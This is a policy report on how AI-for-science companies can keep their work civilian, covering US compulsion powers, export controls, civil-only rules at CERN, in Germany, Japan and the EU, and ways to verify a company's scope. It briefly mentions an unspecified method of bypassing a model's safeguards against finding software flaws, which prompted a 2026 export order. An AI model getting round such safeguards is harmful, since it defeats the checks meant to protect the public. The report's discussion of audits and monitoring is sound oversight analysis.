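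Under the Commerce Department's Defense Production Act regulations, a company may reject a priority order for a product it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company makes the product only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

Discovery Loop could try the last of these defences, since it has announced no product and is its own first customer. It would lose this defence once it began selling access to its system. Lila and Periodic are in a weaker position because they already sell, or plan to sell, experiments to outside companies. The Pentagon could order a search for a heat-resistant alloy and argue that they offer everyone the same service with a different target. A company with a published rule against weapons work could answer that the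 rule is one of its regular terms, and its argument would be stronger if it had applied the rule to every customer from the start. It is unclear whether a court would treat a usage policy as a regular term of sale, or whether the government could make a company retrain a model to remove its refusals.

### Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown

Under US export law, giving a foreign national access to sensitive technology inside the United States can count as an export. The Commerce Department, which issues export licences, can restrict a company's product without first writing a general rule. It can notify the company by letter, called an "is informed" notice, that the product now needs a licence.

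Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not bar American users, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

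The letter gave no specific reason for the order. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method of bypassing the safeguards against using Fable 5 to find software flaws. It considered the method minor and said that other public models could find the same flaws. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Neither side attributed the order to the dispute over military use, though the official also complained of a lack of trust.

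The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. He had therefore obtained commitments about how the company runs its product without buying anything from it.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the law is unsettled on whether an AI provider "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. Members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the consultation process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model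 export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. If he is right, officials can restrict a model very quickly and with few checks.

The department had already applied export controls to scientific and technical software. It restricted a type of AI software for analysing satellite images in 2020 and software for DNA synthesisers in 2021. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement about six weeks later. Discovery Loop lists biology and chip design among its future fields.

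An order like the one in June could badly affect automated-science companies. Their staff and customers include many foreign researchers, who might be unable to work if they lost access to the system. A company that builds its agent on someone else's language model could also lose that model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in. Software and research findings that a company has published openly are mostly exempt from these rules.

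Export controls do not let the government order a company to work for the Pentagon. They can help a company limit its work to civilian uses by keeping its technology from foreign armies. But officials could use export licences as leverage, and a company that needs one to serve foreign customers may hesitate to refuse the government's other requests.

### Secrecy orders and patents

An invention secrecy order starts with a patent application. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows defence agencies any applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. The inventor can claim compensation. Breaking an order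 can lead to two years in prison.

In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had designed at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government withdrew it after protests. No secrecy order on an AI system for science is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since recipients are barred from disclosing their inventions. A company can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, but it would then have to keep the invention as a trade secret or let competitors copy it.

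A company also can't use a patent to block military use. Under a separate federal law, the US government and its contractors may use any patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can sue only for reasonable compensation. If Periodic patented a new superconductor, the Navy could have a contractor make it for submarine detectors, even if Periodic's licence terms forbade it. The contractor could learn how to make the material from the patent, which has to explain it.

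### China and France

Under China's policy of military-civil fusion, companies, universities and the armed forces are supposed to share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and has chaired the commission that directs it. Much of the policy works through subsidies, joint laboratories and military contracts, and it does not make every Chinese company part of the military. But China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company that refused would have little hope of winning in court, as Anthropic did against the US government in California, or of campaigning publicly against the demand. A Chinese laboratory's promise to do only civilian science therefore gives outsiders much less assurance than an American laboratory's.

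European governments can also compel companies to work for them. A French law of 2023 lets the cabinet requisition people, companies, goods and services by decree, with compensation, when a present or foreseeable threat endangers the population, the territory or activities essential to the nation. On paper this power reaches at least as far as the Defense Production Act, and the company need not have sold to the army before. The threat must be serious, though, and a quarrel over contract terms would hardly qualify. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Anthropic fight "could not take this shape" in Europe. That may be true of the blacklist, since no European government is known to have tried to cut a domestic AI company off from all its military's suppliers.

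### Never selling and selling with limits

A company that has never sold to the US military avoids the pressures that depend on a contract. The Pentagon can't demand new terms for a product it doesn't have, or claim that withdrawing the product would endanger an operation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the supply-chain designation because Claude was already in the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work. The same designation would mostly exclude a drug-discovery company from a market it had chosen to avoid. Trump's threat of prosecution also concerned a phase-out, which applies only to an existing supplier.

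The company would still need to know whether its customers do military work. If an aerospace contractor used the company's materials software on a missile, the company could lose that customer because of a designation. It would also be vulnerable to a ban like the one Hegseth announced on all dealings with military suppliers. Discovery Loop rents computing power from Alphabet, which sells to the Pentagon, so such a ban could stop its experiments within days. The California ruling makes such a ban unlawful for now, but a higher court could reverse it.

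Declining military work does little to protect a company from the government's other powers. The June export order depended on what Anthropic's models could do, so the government could just as well have issued it if Anthropic had never had a military customer. The Defense Production Act also applies whether or not a company has military customers, although this can affect its grounds for rejecting an order. A company whose system had a unique capability would be a natural candidate for both kinds of order.

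One advantage of selling with limits is that the customer comes to depend on the product, which gives the company bargaining power. Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and the government discussed using Mythos for cyber defence while it was defending the blacklist in court. A science company that has always refused military work lacks this bargaining power. But Anthropic's bargaining power did not preserve its two limits, and dependence on its product gave the Pentagon a reason to fight over them. A company that wants no military work at all is safer never starting, provided it also keeps its system out of its customers' defence projects.

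## Earlier attempts to keep research civilian

Automated-science companies are too new to show whether a decision to stay out of military work lasts, but some public institutions have tried to stay out for decades. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has kept a treaty ban on military work since 1954. Similar rules elsewhere have weakened, especially since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bavaria has forbidden its universities to commit themselves to purely civilian research, and in December 2025 the European Union made exceptions to the civil-only rule of Horizon, its main research programme. Japan's science council has not withdrawn its statements against military research, but more universities now apply for the defence ministry's money.

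### CERN's convention

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". It must also publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The duty to publish supports the ban because a laboratory that can't keep its results secret is of little use for developing weapons.

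CERN's convention bans military work, and every member state must accept any change to it in writing, so a single government can keep the ban in place. The members pay for CERN roughly in proportion to their national incomes, so it doesn't need military customers to cover its costs. Its staff are not allowed to take instructions from any government.

The convention doesn't define "military requirements", so CERN's managers have to interpret the phrase, mostly when they choose partners. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025), a collection by scientists who campaign for such rules, includes an account by the physicist John Ellis. He once visited a possible partner with CERN's director-general, and the talks ended after the hosts mentioned their work on military lasers. CERN turned down another institute when a background check showed that it worked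 on ballistic missiles. Some of CERN's partners have military research groups, but a fence across the campus separates those groups from the civilian ones, and only the civilian groups may work with CERN.

CERN has much less control over its roughly 12,000 visiting researchers, who come from more than 100 countries. Their institutes have agreed to use the results of the cooperation only for non-military purposes. Ellis admits it is difficult to monitor whether every visitor keeps to this agreement. In both of his examples, CERN learned of the military work before any cooperation began, and he doesn't describe a case where CERN caught someone afterwards.

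CERN also licenses its inventions to companies. CERN's *Technology Scouting and Promotion to Contract* explains that these contracts prohibit military applications, which publishing a technology cannot do. The duty to publish therefore also makes it easier for armies to use CERN's work. The best-known example is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN in 1989. CERN released it for anyone to use in 1993, and armies use it every day without breaking any agreement with CERN.

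CERN's ban on military work has not changed since 2022, and CERN now applies it to AI, which its staff may use "for non-military purposes only". However, its civilian purpose did not keep it out of a dispute between governments. CERN worked with Soviet scientists throughout the Cold War, but it let its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024.

CERN's record may make treaty bans on military work look slightly more effective than they are, because its member states have their own weapons laboratories and an army has little use for a particle collider. An institute that designed drugs or trained AI models would have faced more pressure to allow military work under the same wording.

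### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause commits a German university or research institute to work only for civilian and peaceful purposes. The first dates from 1946, when the Technical University of Berlin opened under an Allied ban on military research. Its predecessor had helped develop the V2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. The university's senate reaffirmed the clause in 1991. Altmann and colleagues count more than 70 institutions with civil clauses, and most adopted them after long discussions among researchers, students and administrators.

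These clauses never kept military research out of Germany. The defence ministry has funded it since the 1950s, including at institutes of the Fraunhofer Society.

Most civil clauses are voluntary declarations. *Militarisierung der Forschung*, a working paper from the trade union Ver.di, quotes the engineering academy acatech as saying that in 2022 only the states of Bremen and Thuringia had a civil clause in their higher-education laws. Each university interprets its own wording, and a researcher may be the only person who knows enough about a project to see a problem. Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences want every institution to have an ethics commission for dual-use questions, but these commissions are meant to advise researchers.

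Journalists have found military links that universities had not publicised. In 2013 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the Pentagon had paid German universities and research institutes more than $10 million since 2000. Not all recipients had civil clauses, so the total doesn't show how many broke one.

Since 2022, most of the pressure to change civilian-only research policies has come from governments and managers. In June 2024 the directors of DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether it should still limit itself to civilian research, and opponents of a change started a petition. The federal coalition that took office in Germany in 2025 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research.

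Bavaria went furthest, with a law in July 2024 that prohibited civil clauses. ZaPF's *Zivilklauseln und Geopolitik*, a set of slides from a physics students' conference, quotes other provisions that allowed military use of research results and said universities "should" cooperate with the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Universities had to cooperate if the state ministry found, at the Bundeswehr's request, that national security required it.

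In the Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024), a supporter of the law argued that a university limits its own academic freedom when it forbids some directions of research. This is a fair objection on behalf of a professor who wants to work with the army. Defenders of the clauses reply that academics aren't free either if they have to accept military projects because they lack money.

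A teachers' union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law, and Bavaria's constitutional court ruled on 3 March 2026. It upheld the general instruction to cooperate (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026) but struck down the compulsory part because it violated academic freedom and the rule of law (Bayerische Staatskanzlei, 2026). The state may still prohibit civil clauses, according to Stemmler's *Zum Abschuss freigegeben* (2026). A Bavarian university can't decline military projects on behalf of everyone who works there, though an individual professor presumably still can decline one.

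### The Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan, whose 210 members represent about 840,000 researchers, was founded in 1949. A year later, it declared that scientists would never take part in research for war, because it regretted their help in the Second World War. It issued a similar statement in 1967, after the public learned that the US military had given the Physical Society of Japan money for a conference (The Japan Times, 2017). The council can't punish anyone who ignores these statements.

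Earlier attempts to keep Japanese research civilian became much more relevant in 2015, when Japan's defence ministry began to fund university research directly. The programme's budget rose from ¥300 million in its first year to ¥11 billion in 2017, according to The Japan Times (2017).

The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed the two earlier statements but did not tell universities to refuse the money. The council objected that the ministry chose projects likely to help develop defence equipment and that its officials supervised them. It asked each university to review proposals that might serve military research. It also advised caution about funding sources before a project starts, since others may use the results for military purposes against the scientists' wishes.

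The ministry's terms address some of these worries. According to *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021), researchers may publish their results, the ministry will not classify the results as secret, and its programme officers will not interfere in the research. But the ministry still chooses the projects, and it can use the results that researchers publish.

The council's opposition seems to have discouraged applications to the programme for some years. Universities submitted almost 60 in 2015 and only about ten in 2020, although far more money was available. Applications have since recovered, to more than 100 in 2025. In 2022 the council's president told the government that it had become hard to separate dual-use research neatly from other work, though the council said its 2017 position stood.

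In 2022 Japan started a programme that uses civilian funding agencies to pay for research on technologies important to economic security, some of which could serve defence. A university could therefore refuse all defence ministry money and still work on a drone or sensor that the armed forces want.

The government has some influence over the council. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the council's 105 nominees, according to JFSS's *Leakage of Dual-Use Technology via Japanese Academia*, which is critical of the council. In 2025 parliament voted to turn the council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026, with auditors appointed by the prime minister. The government said this would make the council more independent, but many scientists feared it would make it less so.

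### Horizon's civil-only rule

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, requires its projects to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Applicants describe the purpose of their project, and the European Commission and its reviewers judge whether it is civil. An arms manufacturer may take part in a civil project, and an army may later use the results. The EU funds military research separately, through the European Defence Fund.

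Horizon's rule does little to prevent surveillance, because the work of police and border guards counts as civil. The previous programme, Horizon 2020, gave about €8 million to ROBORDER, a project to patrol borders with drones and other robots. It also gave €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, which tested software meant to detect lies from travellers' faces. Border agencies were the intended users of both projects.

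A project's official purpose can be civil even if one partner learns something useful for its weapons business. Journalists in Spain found universities working with Israel Aerospace Industries, an arms manufacturer, in EU-funded projects. Agustín Sabio Vera writes in Altmann and colleagues' collection that money from Horizon Europe and the EU's defence fund has sometimes benefited companies whose technology is reportedly used in Gaza. Since December 2024 the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium has therefore reviewed a project's partners as well as its purpose. It reportedly stops collaborations that have dual-use potential and involve partners in countries it considers problematic, currently Iran, Israel and Russia.

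The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (December 2025) made two exceptions to the civil-only rule. Both apply to the European Innovation Council (EIC) Accelerator, which supports start-ups and other small companies. The Accelerator may now support work with possible dual uses if that work also advances a civilian use, and it may invest directly in companies that are expanding in critical defence technologies. The EU launched a €100 million call for such companies in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026).

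The regulation calls this a "targeted exception" and leaves the rest of the current programme civil. It also requires the Commission to monitor how the exceptions are used. But the EU is planning a much wider change for the next programme, which will run from 2028 to 2034. In July 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, told Science|Business that the next programme would be "open to dual use by default". She called the division between civil and defence applications "very often artificial".

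That September, national research ministers accepted dual-use projects on condition that the programme limited them, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. The draft position in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (June 2026) adopts a "dual-use by design" approach and would let the EIC support defence-focused technology, up to a fixed share of part of the budget. Christian Ehler, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, told Science|Business that he was "relatively sceptical" about merging civil and military research.

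By November 2026 Parliament was asking for a budget of €200 billion, according to the EPP Group's *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (2026). The Commission had proposed €175 billion. There appears to be no final law yet, so the limits on military work could still change. A return to a purely civil programme looks unlikely, because the Commission and the national governments want to admit dual-use projects. A forthcoming study suggests giving dual-use technologies priority in the next EU budget, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026).

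*Making the most of EU research and innovation investments* favours rethinking the rule and argues that Europe can remain a peace project and still use its research to defend itself. Opponents worry about secrecy and the loss of foreign partners. The 2025 exceptions give these concerns some support, since only companies in the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries can receive the new defence investments, and foreign-controlled companies face further conditions.

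### Purpose, money and results

The four institutions restrict different things, and some combine several kinds of rule.

| What the rule restricts | Examples | What someone has to check | Main gap | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a project | CERN's convention, Horizon's civil-only rule, German civil clauses | The proposal and the work | A civil project can have military results | CERN's rule unchanged since 1954; Horizon's has had exceptions since 2025 |
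| Source of the money | Japanese universities' refusal of defence ministry grants | The funding agreement | A civilian agency can pay for the same work | Applications fell after 2015 but have since recovered |
| Use of the results | CERN's licences and cooperation agreements | What every recipient does | Anyone can use published results | Still in force, but compliance is largely unknown |

Restrictions on the use of results are the hardest to enforce, because an institution has to keep watching people it doesn't employ, possibly for decades. By comparison, a funder's name is usually in the accounts, and a reviewer can read a proposal before the work starts.

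Rules about purpose have lasted longest, but CERN's has held up much better than Horizon's despite similar wording. The main difference is who can change them. Every CERN member state has to agree to a change, whereas the EU changed Horizon's rule by ordinary legislation, which no single government can block. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, a minister issued guidelines in 2018 that relaxed a 1990s ban on public money for military research at civil institutions. German universities could keep their clauses only while the state allowed it.

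### What a company can copy

A company can copy most of CERN's everyday practice by researching possible partners, refusing those that work on weapons, and banning military use in every licence. It can also require a customer with a defence division to keep that division away from its system, though permissions on a shared computer account are harder to inspect than a fence. A company that hosts its own system has an advantage over CERN because it can cut off a customer and doesn't have to publish everything. But if it withholds results, outsiders lose the assurance that CERN gives by publishing its own.

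A company that wants to avoid helping to track people would need to name police, border and intelligence work in its restrictions, as well as the armed forces, rather than copy the word "civil" from Horizon. The Japanese example suggests that it should also look at what a project is for, even if a health or energy ministry is paying.

No company can copy CERN's treaty. CERN's members pay for physics without expecting a profit, and no single member can lift the ban on military work. A company's investors expect a return and can usually vote to change its purpose, though a trust with the power to block such a change would come close to the veto that each CERN member has. A company also could not appeal to academic freedom against its own government, as defenders of the Bavarian universities did.

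Public money commits a company to civilian work less firmly than it commits CERN. A civil-only grant restricts only the project it pays for, so a company could use one to develop a new battery material and sell a different material to a missile maker. A start-up that chose the EIC Accelerator in 2024 because it was purely civil would now share the scheme with defence companies. It could keep its own restriction, but its funder would no longer help it do so.

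## How outsiders can check that a company keeps to its scope

CERN publishes its results, but a company that sells access to an AI system usually keeps its customers, contracts and logs private. Outsiders can sometimes find out who the customers are, but rarely what they do with the system, and even the supplier may not know. Microsoft cut off an Israeli surveillance project in 2025 only after journalists had exposed it, and an earlier review by the company had found nothing wrong. Use is even harder to check on classified networks or when customers run their own copies of the system.

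### Six statements that someone can test

Nobody can test the claim "Our AI is not used for military or surveillance purposes," because it covers every possible user and defines neither purpose. A company could replace it with six narrower statements, each of which a particular kind of record could disprove. In the table, "security agency" means a military, intelligence, police or border agency.

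| Statement | Record that would show a breach | Who can see the record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers: no security agency has a contract or account with us | A contract, invoice or account in an agency's name | The company and the agency; the public, if the agency lists the purchase | Purchases through a reseller or contractor |
| Revenue: we take no money from security agencies, or from contractors for these agencies' projects | A payment or a grant agreement | The company, its accountants and perhaps its main investors | Free trials, and contractors that don't say what a project is for |
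| Resale: no partner passes our product on to a security agency | A reseller's sales report or a subcontract | The reseller; the company, if it has a right to ask | Sales further down the chain, or inside a larger product |
| Model access: no security agency can query or run our model | A login record, or a copy of the model on an agency's computers | The company, for a model it hosts; only the agency, for a copy | Borrowed accounts and leaked copies |
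| Use: nobody uses our system for weapons, targeting or human tracking | The request, the answer and the plan of the project they belong to | The customer; the company, if it keeps logs and may read them | Harmless-looking steps in a forbidden project |
| Published results: we have found no military or surveillance work that builds on our papers or code | A patent, paper or manual that cites them | Anyone | Secret work, and work that doesn't cite its sources |

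A company can keep one of these promises and break another. For example, a company that gives an air force a free trial has a military customer but no military revenue. The promise about use matters most to the people whom an army might target or a police force might follow, but it is also the hardest to test, because the customer usually holds the records that would show whether the company kept it.

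The statement about published results covers only what the company has found. The company could search each year for patents that cite its work, as *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* did for computer vision.

### Purchasing records and freedom-of-information requests

Governments publish details of many of their purchases. For example, a notice on the British government's Find a Tender service shows that the National Physical Laboratory won a contract worth £67,472.48 on 19 August 2025. A similar notice showing that a company had sold to an army would disprove the company's claim to have no military customers.

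A missing contract notice proves much less than a published one. Public databases leave out classified contracts, and they list sales through a reseller under the reseller's name. One agreement can also cover many suppliers. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes USAi, a service through which US government employees can try several companies' AI tools. According to USAi's website, one agreement replaces "the need for separate contracts" with each supplier. Searching contract records for a supplier's name may therefore not show which agencies use its model.

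Journalists and campaigners can also request a contract under freedom-of-information laws. These laws generally apply to public bodies, not companies, so the requester has to guess which agency made the purchase. The agency may then withhold the useful parts. In one British government contract on Contracts Finder, officials removed the supplier representative's name under the exemption for personal data, and other material under the exemption for commercial interests.

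Requests for government contracts can be slow. The Intercept sued over the Pentagon's July 2025 AI contracts, and its report came out 14 months after the companies signed them. Biddle wrote that only one of the contracts released by then covered a classified network, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. Such a request can correct the public record, but it is too slow to stop a contract before work begins.

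### What investors can see

Companies listed on an American stock exchange must report when a single customer provides at least a tenth of their revenue, though they don't have to name the customer. The federal government counts as one customer. The rule would reveal a small company's dependence on the Pentagon, but a $200 million contract is far too small to trigger it at Google.

Discovery Loop, Lila and Periodic are private companies, so they do not have to publish accounts like these. Their main investors can negotiate a right to see the accounts and important contracts, usually if they agree to keep the details confidential. An investor that found a military customer could object in private or sell its shares, but might not be free to tell the public.

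Investors can learn even less about classified work. The US government shows a classified contract only to people who have a security clearance and need the information for their job. Owning shares provides neither, so a fund could own a tenth of a company and still not be allowed to know what it does for an intelligence agency. The accounts may include the income in a larger total without describing the product or its purpose. Contractors with a lot of classified work commonly warn shareholders in their annual reports that they can't describe it fully. Investors can still ask how much revenue comes from classified work, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning.

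### Usage logs and a sampling example

A company that hosts its own system can log who used it, what they asked and what it answered. These logs are the best evidence about use that the company is likely to have, but they also contain customers' unpublished research. A drug company, for example, would not want a campaign group to read its research. An independent auditor who promises confidentiality could read a random sample of the logs instead.

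The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe a real company. Suppose that one session in 10,000 breaks the rules. If an auditor reads one session at random, the chance that it is clean is 1 − 0.0001, or 0.9999. The chance that 10,000 random sessions are all clean is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 63%.

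With 30,000 sessions, the chance rises to about 95%. Reading that many at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can draw at random from all the sessions and recognises every breach, and neither is likely to be entirely true. If the auditor recognises only half the breaches, the chance of finding one falls to 39% with 10,000 sampled sessions and 78% with 30,000. Breaches would be hard to recognise in research, where civilian and military requests often look the same. And if the company leaves one customer's sessions out of the logs it hands over, the auditor can't find out from them what that customer did, however many sessions it samples.

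A clean audit also doesn't show that there were no breaches. If 300 of a company's ten million sessions in a year broke the rules, an audit of 30,000 sessions would miss all of them about 41% of the time. One of those breaches could matter more than all the others, for instance if it produced the design of a nerve agent.

Auditors can do better by using what they know about customers to choose which sessions to read. If a company has 200 customers, the auditor can check all of them for links to weapons makers and police forces, then read more sessions from those that raise doubts. This is closer to how CERN checks its partners, and it catches a military customer whose individual requests all look harmless.

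### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's surveillance agency. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, its commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a plan to give the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit used this area to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day. The system began running in 2022, and The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call exposed it on 6 August 2025.

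TRT World reports that the journalists had a cache of leaked Microsoft documents as well as sources outside the company. Microsoft told The Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the case in its database of AI incidents, but its *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) draws on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

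Microsoft had already investigated once. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents, and had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service or used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the firm or release its report. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds supplied by other companies.

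After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the reviewers had examined the company's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They still found evidence that supported parts of the article, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

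At least some of the evidence was therefore in Microsoft's business records, which the company was free to read. The May reviewers may have missed it because they had no specific allegation to follow. A company's announcement that it has found no misuse is weak evidence unless the company explains which records it searched and what it was looking for.

On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It kept the ministry as a customer for other products, such as translation and software, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to an extract from The Guardian in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates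 IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft ended its part in the project, but there is no sign that this ended the surveillance.

Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Microsoft's five-page *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which the company wrote itself, announces stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews of how customers use sensitive services, and more guidance for staff. A month earlier, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups had asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings, according to a post by the digital rights group EFF. Outsiders still can't compare Covington's findings with Microsoft's account of them.

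### Employees as a source of evidence

*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. Microsoft is now reviewing how it manages security clearances in certain countries. An employee with a foreign clearance may know about a breach but be legally barred from reporting it to the company's managers.

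*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that outside journalism and the legal review moved Microsoft to act, not staff criticism or whistleblowing. It is right about Microsoft's official channels, but somebody leaked documents to the journalists, who might not have had a story without them.

Microsoft has since added a section to its internal reporting website where employees can anonymously raise concerns about how customers use its technology. This helps only if employees trust the managers who read the reports. Employees who go to the press take a bigger risk. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, waste or danger to the public, so they may not protect someone who reports a lawful military sale that breaks a company's own promise. A company that wants its staff to report breaches of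 scope would have to promise in their employment contracts to protect them when they do.

### Classified networks and copies that customers run

When a customer runs a model on a classified network, the model and its logs stay on computers with no connection to the public internet. During its work for the Pentagon, Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do. A supplier with security-cleared staff on site, as OpenAI says it has, may see more, but those employees can't tell the public what they learn.

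Secrecy also defeats the other methods. Agencies can refuse freedom-of-information requests for classified records. An auditor needs the government's permission to enter a classified site, and an employee who describes a classified operation to a journalist may go to prison. Congressional committees and the Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified programmes, but their job is to find illegality and waste, so they have no particular reason to check whether a lawful operation broke a supplier's promise.

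Use is also hard to check when customers run their own copies of a model, even if no secrecy law applies. If a police force downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer receives no logs. The public learned about ChatBIT, the Chinese military researchers' version of Llama, because the researchers described it in a paper. A developer can mark each copy, as Google does with AlphaFold 3, to trace a leaked copy to whoever received it, but the mark doesn't show what the recipient did with it.

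The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) that a company's red lines "function primarily as signaling" unless they have enforceable technical and contractual safeguards. This is largely true for a company that has handed over a copy of its model, though it can still refuse to supply the next version.

### Turner's framework for government contracts

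Alex Turner wrote *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) for Google while he still worked there, and later published it for any company that sells AI to governments. The proposal sets two limits. A person must exercise appropriate control over each decision to attack a target. Agencies may not use the AI to search bulk data and build profiles of people who are not already individual subjects of an investigation, with exceptions for war zones abroad.

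A review body of seven senior people would check whether contracts stay within these limits. At least four would come from AI research, two from the teams that serve government customers, and one from a field such as law or ethics. They would see the full terms of each contract and normally have ten business days to review a risky one before the company could go ahead. Contracts that seem unrelated to targeting or profiling would proceed at once, with a yearly audit of a representative sample.

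The body couldn't block a contract. If it found a breach, the chief scientist or chief executive could still go ahead after explaining why in writing. Each year, the company would report the number of these decisions to its AI employees. To abolish the body, managers would have to give those employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Google's managers gave no such notice before they deleted the company's 2018 prohibitions.

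The most useful part of Turner's proposal is probably its rules on where the AI runs. For work close to targeting or profiling, the company could supply its AI only from its own cloud or on customers' machines that stay connected to the company. It would monitor use and be able to suspend the service within 72 hours. Disconnected networks would get only narrow models for tasks such as translation or predicting repairs, under licences that expire after a year. The company would not monitor these copies. Their safety would depend on removing the model's other abilities so thoroughly that restoring them would not be worth the effort, and research on unlearning gives little reason to expect such thorough removal to be easy.

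Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances. They would read the classified details and tell the others, in unclassified terms, whether a system met the limits and why. Turner treats these summaries as the company's own documents, which the government cannot classify. The government might well disagree, because under US rules classified information stays classified when someone paraphrases it. Turner anticipates this dispute and would give a cleared member an outside lawyer. But if the lawyer confirmed a real legal risk, the member could stay silent, and the other members might learn very little.

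The framework would let employees check on their managers, but it would give outsiders little they could verify directly. The yearly report would go only to the company's AI employees and would give the number of breaches without describing them. A company lawyer would attend every meeting so that the body's findings were legally privileged, which means people suing the company could not normally obtain them. The company could waive the privilege when the findings helped its case. Turner needed executives to accept the plan, and this protection is a reasonable concession for getting honest findings written down.

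The Microsoft case shows another gap. The framework exempts ordinary cloud storage and computing, so Unit 8200 could have kept its archive of phone calls. The framework's limits would have applied to the AI services, but those limits let armed forces use AI to identify previously unknown people in areas of active conflict abroad, which included Gaza. Part of the work might therefore have passed the review.

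Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. Google could then have used them as a reason to reject the deal, which would have been more than it got from the contract it signed.

### Proposals for verifying limits on military AI

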